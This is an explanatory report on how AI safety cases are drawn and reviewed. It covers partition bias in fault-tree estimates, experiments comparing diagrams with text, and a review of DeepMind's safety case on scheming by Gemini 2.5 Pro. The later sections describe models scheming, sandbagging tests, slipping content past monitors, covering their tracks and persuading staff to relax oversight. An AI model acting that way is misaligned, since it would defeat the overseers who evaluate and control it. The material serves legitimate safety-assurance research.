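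In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories. The effect appeared both for separate events and for continuous quantities, which an analyst divides into intervals. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking others for probabilities, were susceptible. Fox and Clemen argued that the effect could not be fully explained by how easily the listed possibilities came to mind, by ambiguity in the categories, or by subjects' guesses about what the experimenter wanted.

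*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* turns the idea into a model that mixes a person's underlying belief with equal shares. If w is the weight on equal shares, a simple version for a group of causes is

judged share = (1 − w) × believed share + w × (branches the group fills ÷ all branches)

In the car experiment, the three missing branches and "other" fill four of the seven branches in the full tree, but only one of the four in a pruned tree. Suppose a reader believes that this group causes 45% of failures, and gives half the weight to equal shares:

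Full tree: 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 4/7 = 0.51

Pruned tree: 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.35

The reader's belief is the same in both cases, but pruning lowers the answer by 16 percentage points. The answer from the full tree is also wrong, in the opposite direction. If Fox and Clemen are right, comparing a pruned tree with a full one overstates how far the pruned answer is from the reader's real belief. In this example the comparison gives 16 points, but the actual distance is 10.

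The size of the fall depends on the weight:

| Weight on equal shares | Judged share, full tree | Judged share, pruned tree | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 32 |

This account explains the results on splitting and detail well. At half weight, a branch that the reader believes causes 15% of failures gets 14.6% when it is one of seven branches, and a total of 20% when the author splits it in two, making eight. That 37% increase is not far from the 30% in the experiment. Adding detail beneath a branch leaves the number of branches unchanged, so this account predicts no effect. Availability predicts a larger effect, since a list of specific causes should bring more of them to mind.

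But equal shares cannot explain all of the original result. The students' estimates for the missing branches and "other" together fell by 33 points with one pruned tree and 38 with the other. Under the model, they could fall by at most 32 points, and only if the students ignored everything they knew about cars. They clearly did not, since they attributed five times as many failures to the battery as to mischief. The mechanics' fall of 23 points would require a weight of about 0.7 on equal shares. With that weight, even a mechanic who was certain that every failure came from the battery would have put it at only 40% in the full tree, but the mechanics' average was 41%. These were small groups of different people, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, the most reasonable reading is that people both start too close to equal shares and fail to think of the missing causes.

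*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a later theory of how people judge probabilities, suggests why knowledge helps. It assumes that people draw samples from memory or imagination and combine them with an initial assumption that all alternatives are equally likely. For example, if this assumption counts as one imaginary case per branch, a reader with a four-branch tree who recalls four real breakdowns gives the assumption half the weight, while a mechanic who recalls 36 gives it a tenth.

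### A replication with 603 people

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) used 603 Americans to repeat four studies by Fox and Rottenstreich. These studies varied the wording of a question instead of the branches of a tree. Some people estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities. Others estimated the chance that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both groups were judging the same event, but the first group's average estimate was 32% and the second's was 27%.

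Ding and Feldman judged the replication mostly successful by criteria they had set in advance, though most of the effects were smaller than in the original. The wording affected the results in three of the four studies. In one of these, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of a job offer. Their estimates averaged 60% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 48% when it suggested ten.

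These results also give a rough idea of how much weight people put on equal shares. In the job example, the equal share falls 40 points, from 50% to 10%, and the answers fell 12 points, which implies a weight of about 0.3. The same calculation for all five questions gives weights from 0.04 to 0.47. These are probably underestimates, because the wording did not fully control how people divided up the possibilities. For example, about a third of those who read the two-way question about Sunday still gave an answer close to one in seven. Even so, a weight of one half looks high for questions like these.

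In the remaining study, people made a choice instead of estimating a number. They could take a certain payment or a larger one that depended on an uncertain event. The wording made no reliable difference, with 21% choosing the gamble in one version and 24% in the other. This is little evidence about whether partition dependence affects decisions when it has shifted people's estimates, because the gamble resembled a question about share prices on which the wording had not reliably changed estimates either.

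### Estimating AI risk

The students did not allow enough for what was missing, even though they saw an explicit warning and an "other" branch. An empty "other" box, or a GSN assumption that the hazard list is complete, is therefore unlikely to make readers of an AI developer's safety argument allow for missing hazards. Naming a hazard seems to help much more, even without detail. In a fault tree for the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, a branch labelled "agents communicate through the shared software service" could have drawn attention to that route before anyone had worked out how the agents might use it.

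Estimates of AI risk are also harder to check than estimates of car faults. A garage can compare its mechanics' estimates with a year of repairs. The company in the coding agent example could check its estimates for ordinary bugs against its incident log and planted faults, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues report that researchers have become better at developing scenarios for such catastrophes, but have few systematic methods for giving them probabilities or comparing their importance.

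Experts' judgements fill the gap. Touzet and colleagues recommend treating these judgements as degrees of belief that analysts can update as evidence arrives, and warn that a recent, high-profile failure may get too much weight. Updating would gradually correct a poor estimate of how often tests miss bugs, but if no evidence arrives about a branch, any distortion from the original diagram would remain.

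Murray and colleagues collect their experts' ranges with the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which orders its questions to try to reduce overconfidence. Discussion may bring up causes that one person would have missed. But if all the experts work from the same diagram, a wider range does not correct for its structure.

The same concern applies to large surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of these risks, assuming current trends continue. The study's examples of catastrophic harm include more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Because the study used one fixed list, its results cannot show how much the answers would change if the list merged two categories or split one.

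Partition dependence can also raise an estimate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) advises assessors to break a complex scenario into steps and estimate each one separately. This makes the questions easier to answer, but each step has only two possible outcomes, that it happens or that it doesn't, so a bias towards equal shares would pull a small probability up towards 50%.

Such errors multiply in the coding agent's fault tree. The original estimates were 1% for a harmful change, 10% for a miss by the tests and 10% for a miss by the reviewer, which gave 0.0001 for all three together. If an expert with those beliefs puts a tenth of the weight on an even chance (50%), the estimates become 5.9%, 14% and 14%. Their product is about 0.0012, more than 11 times the original. Missing branches would push the estimate down, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

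The experiments do not show how often an incomplete diagram leads someone to approve an unsafe system. The students divided up 100 breakdowns that had already happened, with no evidence to inspect, no author to question and no decision to make. Safety reviewers are supposed to look for omissions, and a good reviewer may reject a case because of a missing hazard without estimating its probability. Reviewers also face pressures that the students did not, such as a launch date. The students' lower estimates of total risk are a reason to worry about approvals, but they are indirect evidence.

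Drawing a careful diagram may also count against a developer. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who explains why each route for a leak from buried nuclear waste is improbable, but alarms the audience by showing how many routes there are. If readers respond to AI diagrams in the same way, a company that lists 12 hazards could look less safe than a competitor that lists four and groups the rest under "other". A regulator comparing the two would do better to give both the same list of hazards.

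### Reducing the bias

The safest way to use the results on generating causes is to ask people with relevant knowledge to list hazards before they see the developer's diagram. The developer can then add any hazards the diagram lacks as named branches. This avoids asking non-specialists to judge the "other" branch by how hard it was to think of examples.

An analyst can also use two different trees to ask for the same probabilities. In the worked example, the answers were 0.51 and 0.35, and their average of 0.43 is closer to the reader's belief of 0.45 than either answer alone. The equal-shares model allows a more exact correction. The answers differ by 16 percentage points and the equal shares by 32, so the weight on the equal shares is one half, and the formula then gives 0.45. Each tree should go to different experts, because people who answer both may try to be consistent.

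*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) develops a fuller model for estimating and correcting the bias when experts answer online or in a workbook instead of an interview. The model also accounts for the influence of an expert's previous answers on the next one. Any such correction depends on the model being right. The simple formula fails in the car experiment, because the students' answers produce a weight above one, which is impossible. An analyst who got that result from a panel of AI experts should add branches to the tree and ask again, because the experts are probably overlooking causes as well as starting from equal shares.

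## Experiments comparing diagrams with text and tables

The experiments on pruning bias compared one fault tree with another, so they do not show whether readers would have judged better from a table or prose. Testing that requires presenting the same content in two formats. Researchers have done this with argument diagrams, security risk models and safety standards, but they have measured different things. A reader may like a diagram, read it quickly and answer questions about it correctly, and still approve an unsafe system. Few of the experiments recorded whether readers reached the correct verdict, which matters most in a safety review.

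### Drawing an argument before judging it

*An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the experiments closest to a safety review. The participants were 22 staff at MITRE, a US research and development corporation, who all belonged to an internal group interested in intelligence analysis. The diagrams followed Toulmin's account of argument, which also influenced GSN. It has six parts: a claim, the grounds for it, a warrant connecting the grounds to the claim, backing for the warrant, a rebuttal listing exceptions, and a qualifier such as "presumably". In Toulmin's own example, the claim is that Harry is a British citizen and the ground is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born there are generally British citizens, the backing is the relevant law, and one exception is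 a child of foreign parents.

Twelve participants read an article arguing that better health care in the US can also be cheaper. The other ten read one arguing that the Saudi monarchy would not survive the next ten years. The researchers had edited both articles to seem reasonable but contain serious gaps, such as not addressing any counterargument. Participants rated the argument's soundness on a five-point scale, worked through a six-page tutorial, filled in a blank Toulmin diagram of the article, and then rated the argument again. Because both arguments were flawed, the researchers counted a lower second rating as an improvement.

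The average rating of the health care article fell by 0.6 points. The Saudi article's rose by 0.2, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers had written the Saudi article to match the parts of Toulmin's model, and they suggest that drawing may help most when the original text is poorly organised.

The fall of 0.6 is weak evidence. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that drawing makes people less critical. On a two-sided test, chance alone would produce a change this large about 9% of the time. The experiment also had no control group, so participants might have become just as critical by rereading the article for the 44 minutes they spent, on average, on the diagram and the second rating. No one rated a sound article, so the experiment can't show whether drawing improved participants' judgement or made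 them more suspicious of every argument.

The ten diagrams of the Saudi argument varied widely, from 1 to 22 grounds and from 98 to 1,205 words. Nine of the ten included at least one rebuttal, although the article contained none. Some participants may have added rebuttals from their own knowledge because the template had a space for them. A safety reviewer who did the same could hide a gap in the developer's argument, because the diagram would be more complete than the argument itself.

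### Reading someone else's diagram

A reviewer usually receives a finished diagram. To test this situation, Cheikes and colleagues gave 20 of the participants someone else's diagram of an article they had not yet read. These participants rated the argument from the diagram, then read the article and rated it again. Reading the diagram took about 10 minutes, and reading the article took about 28.

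Participants gave the Saudi argument roughly the same ratings in the diagrams as in the article, but they rated the health care argument 1.2 points less sound in the diagrams. Cheikes and colleagues think it more likely that the diagrams were confusing than that they exposed weaknesses the article hid, because participants who found the diagrams harder to understand tended to show a larger difference between the two ratings. Participants also read the article straight after the diagram, so they had little time to forget any weaknesses they had noticed.

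Participants still agreed, on average, that the health care diagrams accurately reflected the article. So when a reviewer thinks a diagram is accurate, a developer shouldn't treat that as evidence that reviewers would reach the same verdict from the diagram as from the full report.

*On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (Mardah, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023) compared text with interactive graphs. Twenty-five postgraduate students each read a debate as text, then a debate on another topic as a graph. In the graph, coloured boxes marked conclusions, claims and premises, and coloured lines showed which statements supported or attacked others.

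| Measure | Text | Graph | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who liked the format | 9 | 21 | Yes |
| Median workload, from 0 to 100 | 64 | 48 | Yes |
| Median time | 11 min 13 s | 13 min 5 s | Yes |
| Median score for recalling the claims, from 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | No |

Thirteen students changed their position after using the graph and ten after reading the text, and the size of the change did not differ reliably between the formats. The debates had no correct answer, so the experiment did not measure whether either format led to better verdicts. Mardah and colleagues conclude that the graphs helped interpretation overall, but their strongest results concern preference and effort.

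Even those results may not be due to the graph itself. Every student used the text first, so the second task may have felt easier because of practice. The graph version also had sliders for rating each claim and a set of critical questions for testing each premise. A text version with the same sliders and questions might have been just as popular.

In *Text vs. graphs in argument analysis* (2021), 20 participants analysed political debates with a text editor and a graph editor. The study reports trade-offs between the two. The participants were working out an argument for themselves, which is closer to writing a safety case than to reviewing one.

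Studies of argument-mapping courses have had mixed results. Mardah and colleagues cite a study in which teaching based on collaborative argument diagrams improved students' analytical reasoning, but the only experiment on teaching with Toulmin diagrams that Cheikes and colleagues found from 1990 to 2003 showed no advantage over a control group. A successful course shows that practice in drawing arguments can improve reasoning, including reasoning about ordinary prose. That could justify training reviewers to map arguments, but it doesn't show that an untrained reviewer will judge a safety case better from a diagram.

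### GSN and its text alternatives

GSN is the most used graphical notation for safety cases and similar arguments, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). Its advocates say that drawing these arguments makes them easier to build and explain. Holloway replied in *Safety Case Notations* (2008) that this is probably true for people who like diagrams, but that others, including Holloway, find GSN confusing or unappealing.

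Holloway rewrote a small GSN argument about a control system in five text formats. They were ordinary prose, prose with labels such as "claim" and "evidence", a numbered outline, a two-column proof like those in school geometry, and nested brackets in the style of the programming language LISP. In the outline format, part of the coding agent's argument might look like this:

- Claim 1.1: The release process stops changes that would break payments.
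  - Evidence 1.1-a: Automated test results
  - Evidence 1.1-b: Record of the reviewer's decisions
- Claim 1.2: The release process stops changes that would leak customer data.
  - Evidence: None yet

The numbering and indentation show how the parts of the argument connect, as GSN's arrows do, and the missing evidence for the second claim is as easy to see as the hollow diamond in the diagram. Holloway did not test any of the formats, and noted that an adequate comparison would be very difficult to design and had apparently never been done.

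Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, proposed two more formats, a monograph that sets out every step in full sentences and a table that can leave some steps unstated. They chose these formats because psychological studies had found that readers new to a subject learn more from fully explicit text, while knowledgeable readers learn more when they have to fill in gaps. The monograph lists its sub-conclusions from the top down but argues for them from the bottom up, because other studies found that readers solve problems better when the outline and the text differ in order. Each assumption should appear only once, since repetition can make an argument more convincing than is justified.

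This is a sensible use of research on reading, but learning from a text is a different task from finding faults in it. An expert who fills in a missing step may understand the system better but fail to notice that the developer never justified the step. Heavner and Holloway did not test their formats on safety reviewers or say which format they thought was better.

Claims about the benefits of more formal notations are not much better supported. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed writing all or part of an assurance argument in a formal language, such as symbolic logic. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none gave substantial evidence for them. Formal logic can also exclude managers and operators who need to understand why a system is supposed to be safe.

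Readers may also misunderstand GSN's own symbols. Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* points out that the definitions of GSN's context element allow several interpretations, and that confidence in a system could be misplaced if readers do not share one. In the coding agent's argument, for example, one reader might take the context box for the hazard list as only a reference to a document, and another as an assurance that the list is correct. An experiment would need to check how participants interpret such a box before attributing their verdicts to the layout.

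The choice of format may also come to depend less on human readers. *LLMs as Judges* converts GSN diagrams into structured prose so that language models can review them. A developer could keep the diagram for its staff and give the prose version to a model, but it would then need evidence of how accurately each of them reviews the argument.

### Looking for support or for doubts

Notation can also affect the people who write safety arguments. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether notation influences how people structure their arguments. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because an author who uses GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. The experiment was about how people build arguments, so it does not show whether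 readers of GSN approve more unsafe systems.

The 2019 paper also discusses BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six safety arguments for the system, each in GSN and as a Bayesian network. For the 2018 certification, it kept GSN but added eliminative argumentation, and searching for doubts uncovered more than 20 problems the earlier work had missed.

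One problem concerned an automated check for faults in code. Programmers were supposed to publish the results whenever they submitted a change for review. When asked whether they followed this process, they said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. But when asked whether they could think of a time when the process was not followed, some admitted that they did not always publish new results after revising a change.

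The company changed the question and the notation at the same time and had no comparison group. Examining the same product a seventh time might have revealed some of these problems anyway. An interviewer could also have asked the second question without a diagram, while preparing a prose report. The case supports asking engineers for counterexamples much more strongly than it supports any particular way of drawing the answers.

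### Diagrams of safety standards

Safety standards are long documents that list what a developer must do, and some researchers have proposed turning them into diagrams. *Do Models Improve the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs?* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot experiment with computer science students. Each student answered six questions about an extract from an aviation or railway software standard. Some had the original text, and others had diagrams in UML, a family of notations that software engineers use to describe systems.

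Twenty-one students took part, but the researchers discarded six sets of answers that showed signs of carelessness. They scored comprehension from 0 to 1 by combining precision (the share of a student's answers that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the student gave).

The average scores were almost the same. After seeing the data, the researchers suspected that one question had put the diagrams at a disadvantage. It asked when particular requirements apply, which the standards set out in compact tables. The diagram versions spread this information over 14 to 17 boxes, joined by 16 to 22 lines. Without this question, scores were clearly higher with the diagrams.

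That lead depended heavily on one student, the only person to get a perfect score. The individual results make it possible to recalculate the averages without that student:

| Average comprehension score | Diagrams | Text |
|---|---|---|
| All questions and students | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Without the student who got a perfect score | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Without the question on when requirements apply | 0.62 | 0.54 |
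| Without that question or that student | 0.56 | 0.54 |

There is no good reason to exclude the best student from the main result, but the effect nearly disappears without that student, so it is too fragile to rely on. Students with the diagrams also scored 24% less per minute. The researchers ran no statistical tests because they intended the pilot mainly to check the experiment's design.

Diagrams did better in a follow-up with 16 students. *An experimental evaluation of the understanding of safety compliance needs with models* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2017) reported that average comprehension was 17% higher with diagrams and comprehension per minute was 15% higher, though neither difference was statistically significant. Students in both experiments saw benefits in the diagrams, but those in the pilot mostly found them hard to understand and those in the follow-up were undecided.

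Both experiments tested whether students could find requirements in a standard. The pilot paper also cites a 2014 experiment by Briand and colleagues that tested something closer to a reviewer's task. It used SysML, a notation for designing whole systems, to trace safety requirements to the relevant parts of a design, which increased the proportion of correct decisions in safety inspections. The tracing may have helped by reducing the material to inspect, which an author can also do with well-chosen extracts of text.

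### Security risks and causal diagrams

Tables have done better than diagrams in some security research. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi tested how well 61 professionals, with an average of nine years' work experience, understood security risk assessments. Each participant used a table, a UML-style diagram or a diagram with icons. Those with tables achieved better precision and recall than those with either kind of diagram. Text labels made the diagrams easier to understand. In earlier experiments, master's students had also done better with tables than with icon diagrams.

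This experiment is some of the best evidence on comprehension because the participants were professionals and the sample was fairly large. It suggests that a company should use a table to tell staff which safeguard addresses which threat. The coding agent's bow-tie diagram, for example, loses little as a table, where a reader can look up the barriers against hidden instructions in one row. But the experiment tested only whether people understood what a risk assessment contained, and a reviewer must also judge whether the assessment is right.

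Small changes to a diagram can also affect how quickly people complete tasks. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) studied risk information added to sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between parts of a system. Participants working with graphical annotations spent 23% less time per task on average. This result concerns how to annotate a diagram, so it is not evidence that diagrams work better than tables.

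Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2018) found that fault trees were also worse than an adapted form of attack graph at helping people understand a cyberattack. An attack graph shows the steps an attacker can take through a system. The result is consistent with the difficulty of showing the order of events in an ordinary fault tree, and it is less relevant to accidents in which order does not matter.

For causal influence diagrams (CIDs), the most relevant research is about diagrams of causes and effects in general. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that causal information helped people choose well in unfamiliar situations, but that people who already knew about a subject could do worse with it than without it. Their experiments covered everyday decisions, such as those affecting health, not the incentives of an AI system. The findings are still a reason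 to test CIDs on experienced engineers as well as students, because engineers may have trouble reconciling a diagram with what they already believe about how the system works.

### Graphs as a sign of credibility

A diagram might also influence readers by looking scientific. In one analysis of 2,300 journal articles, graphs took up an average of 14% of the space in natural science journals and 3% in social science journals. Readers who have noticed this pattern might take a graph as a sign that a text is trustworthy.

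*Comprehending conflicting science-related texts* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 77 university students. Each student read two texts on opposite sides of a controversy, either about biofuels or about radiation from mobile phones. One text came with two graphs and the other with two tables. The graphs and tables repeated information from the text without strengthening its argument. One, for instance, showed how many people said they could not live without their phones. The students then judged whether statements from each text were plausible.

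Overall, graphs did not make the texts more plausible. Their effect depended on how much the students knew about the topic and scientific graphs, which the researchers had measured four weeks earlier. The table gives the estimated share of statements that students found plausible, at one standard deviation above and below average experience.

| Student's experience | Text with graphs | Text with tables | Statistically significant difference |
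|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78% | 74% | No |
| Low | 69% | 77% | Yes |

Graphs had a more positive effect on a text's plausibility when students had more experience, but even at the high level of experience the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest effect was that inexperienced students found the text less plausible with graphs. Isberner and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that unfamiliar types of graph may have made the text harder to process.

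These were graphs of data, and a GSN diagram or fault tree may affect readers differently. If the same pattern holds, a diagram could make a safety case slightly more convincing to an engineer and less convincing to a board member, even if it adds nothing to the argument. An experiment on safety cases should therefore record how confident reviewers are as well as whether they are right.

### An experiment on reviewers' accuracy

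None of these experiments compared how accurately reviewers judge the same safety case in GSN and in text, and no published experiment appears to have filled the gap that Holloway described in 2008. They also didn't test how reviewers judge a system's safety using CIDs, fault trees or bow-ties. The gap matters most for GSN because developers use it to present the safety case itself.

An experiment could start with several short safety cases for systems like the coding agent. For each case, the researchers would write a sound version and versions with one planted flaw each. They would then present every version as a GSN diagram, a numbered outline and ordinary prose, keeping the wording of the claims and evidence the same. Comparing results for GSN and the outline would show the effect of drawing, and comparing results for the outline and the prose would show the effect of explicit structure.

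The flaws should include some that GSN makes visible and some that it does not:

| Planted flaw | Example | Expected result with GSN |
|---|---|---|
| A claim without evidence | Nothing supports the claim about leaks of customer data | Better than prose, similar to the outline |
| Evidence that is not independent | The reviewer sees the test results before deciding | No better than text |
| A missing hazard | No claim covers changes that corrupt backups | No better than text, and possibly worse if the diagram looks complete |

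*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* could supply more flaws, so the researchers would not have to rely on mistakes they invented. It sorts doubts from six published safety arguments into seven broad categories.

Each reviewer would first have equal time to practise with each format. They would then judge some sound cases and some flawed ones, seeing each case only once and using the formats in a random order. For each case, they would approve or reject the system, identify any flaw, and state their confidence. The researchers would also record the time taken and ask which format each reviewer preferred, to see whether people do better with the format they like.

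Experiments comparing formats need to include sound cases as well as flawed ones. Suppose reviewers judge ten of each. With GSN they reject eight of the flawed cases and six of the sound ones, while with prose they reject six of the flawed cases and two of the sound ones. GSN catches more flawed cases, but only 12 of its 20 verdicts are correct, compared with 14 for prose. The better format depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, a question that Holloway thought any evaluation had to address. A regulator might accept many false alarms to catch two more flawed cases if the system could kill thousands of people, but a company reviewing routine software changes might not.

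The experiment would also need many more people than most existing experiments had. If reviewers catch half of the flaws in prose and 65% in GSN, the researchers would need about 170 judgements of flawed cases in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each reviewer judges two flawed cases per format, and the judgements are roughly independent, about 85 reviewers would be enough.

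Recruiting 85 specialists is difficult but possible. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), researchers sent 29 invitations and interviewed 19 people, who averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. At that rate, 85 reviewers would require about 130 invitations, but fewer people would probably agree to spend several hours judging safety cases than to give an interview. A smaller trial with students could test the materials first, but it could not replace the specialists, because several existing experiments suggest that a diagram's effect depends on what its reader already knows.

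The same approach would work for the other notations, with a different flaw planted in each. A CID could omit the arrow from the agent's decision to the test code. A fault tree could treat the tests and the reviewer as independent, and a bow-tie could show one safeguard on several lines as if it were several. Each text version would need the same flaw as its diagram, and the reviewers would need a description of the system detailed enough to reveal it.

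## What reviewers found in real safety cases

Nobody has yet measured how accurately reviewers judge safety cases drawn as diagrams, but outside reviewers have published assessments of several real AI safety cases. One of these, from Google DeepMind, is about scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals) by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) presents this case with a diagram. Anthropic's risk reports argue for similar conclusions in numbered claims. Reviewers found some of the same faults in both, which suggests that the diagram did not cause them.

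### DeepMind's argument

The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it has both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
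2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Let H stand for the ability to cause such harm, S for stealth and A for awareness. The premises are H → (S ∧ A) and ¬S ∨ ¬A, and the conclusion is ¬H. The argument is valid because harm requires both abilities under the first premise, and the model lacks at least one of them under the second. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise.

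DeepMind drew the argument in CAE, with a branch for each premise:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans | Ordinary oversight stops less skilled humans, and the model will face oversight at least as strong |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Expert consensus |
| The model lacks that level of stealth | It did worse than humans on tests of stealth |
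| The model lacks basic situational awareness | It failed tests of situational awareness |

The second premise is true if either of the two claims about test results is true, but the first premise has no such backup. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that harm does not require both abilities, and a 20% chance that each conclusion from the tests is wrong. If these errors are all independent, the chance that at least one premise is false is 1 − 0.9 × 0.96, or about 14%. But sandbagging could make the model fail both sets of tests. If the two conclusions are always wrong together, the chance rises to 28%.

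### Twenty doubts

Barrett and colleagues worked from published papers, apart from a clarification of the top claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end. They listed 20 defeaters and attached each one to the claim it challenged. Half of them were already in DeepMind's paper.

| Part of the argument | Defeaters | Already noted by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | 1 | 0 |
| Severe harm requires both abilities | 11 | 5 |
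| The model lacks at least one ability | 8 | 5 |

More than half of the defeaters challenge the first premise. A reader of the paper could easily overlook this premise, because most of the paper is about the tests. It has its own branch in the diagram, so a reviewer can see that the conclusion depends on it and ask what supports it.

One of the supporting claims is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues cited the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents as counterexamples, neither of which involved skilled concealment. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets this definition, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss of just over $460 million does not.

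Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind was writing about people who set out to sabotage a company. They are still relevant because a saboteur may need little stealth to get a change past the same controls if it looks like an honest mistake. An appendix to the review mentions a closer example from 2008, when the bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on positions a trader had concealed.

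The diagram labels the evidence for the oversight claim "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans. The "expert consensus" on situational awareness consisted of two sources. One, by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but does not establish a minimum level. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness. Both claims appear to be supported on the diagram, and a reader has to open the sources to see how weak the evidence is.

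Barrett and colleagues also objected that one ability might be enough to cause harm. A stealthy model without situational awareness could cause harm if someone put the relevant information in its prompt, and an aware model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommended that DeepMind show the model lacks both abilities. The premises would then be H → (S ∨ A) and ¬S ∧ ¬A. This form is also valid, but the second premise would be false if either set of tests gave the wrong result, instead of only if both did. With the same invented numbers and independent errors, the chance that the second premise is false would rise from 4% to 36%.

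Even this stricter argument would not cover one of the reviewers' own scenarios, which closely resembles the coding agent example. An engineer lets an agent change the settings of a live system. The change passes the automated tests and a reviewer approves it, but an ordinary variation in load later triggers an outage for cloud customers. Barrett and colleagues classify stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary here, so a model with neither could cause the harm. The scenario is a good objection to a claim that the model cannot cause severe harm, but not to a claim about scheming.

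### Gaps around the diagram

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper. In another publication, it declined to set an exact threshold because it thought society should decide that. Barrett and colleagues reply that a developer must still specify the scale of harm its safety case covers. They had to write their own definition before they could review the argument.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the system was the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitors, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. They drew up their own model of the system, with 11 components, and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other components could reduce the abilities the language model itself needs to cause harm. For example,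 memory could help it learn about its situation over many sessions, and the software that runs it could chain together harmless-looking actions.

The hazard analysis was also thin. DeepMind described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. It did not publish a structured list of hazards with their causes and severity, or argue that the set of three threats was complete. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind may have unpublished documents.

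The number of tests was misleading as well. DeepMind gave the model 11 tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them it had to realise that it could not complete a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose the model is twice as likely to fail a test if it lacks situational awareness as if it has it. Eleven independent failures would favour the claim that it lacks situational awareness by a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048, but three would favour it by a factor of only 8. A single evidence node in the diagram would look the same in both cases.

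Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on these tasks, but only weak support to the claims that matter for safety, which are about what the model could do in use. For stealth, two of the five tests provided meaningful evidence: one of whether the model could cover its tracks, and one of whether it could word prohibited content so that a monitor missed it. A third test gave some evidence against DeepMind's conclusion, because models swayed people's decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of cases.

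### A diagram that claimed more than the text

DeepMind's abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. The diagram says a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", omitting both the word "almost" and the restriction to scheming. The diagram also uses the placeholders "model X" and "deployment Y", although the evidence is about particular models.

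After hearing from DeepMind, Barrett and colleagues understood the broader wording to be deliberate. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the whole argument then depends on oversight, one of its weakest parts. An executive who read only the diagram would also conclude more than the paper supports.

The reviewers list several breaches of the rules of CAE. DeepMind's argument treats either of two claims as enough to support the conclusion, which the guidance they used discourages because in practice both are often necessary. This does not make the argument invalid. A more serious breach was attaching evidence directly to claims without explaining the connection. For example, the claim that the test tasks reflect the stealth required for real scheming needed a supporting argument, because it links the test scores to the model's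 behaviour outside the tests.

### Doubts from the first reading

Before the structured review, each team member read the safety case alone and wrote down initial doubts. Between them, they noticed many of the problems they later analyzed in more detail, and they judged the case incomplete. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more problems immediately.

At the end of the project, the team returned to this list and found four significant points that the structured phase had not developed:

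- The case considers whether the model can scheme but not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although the ability might be partial.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
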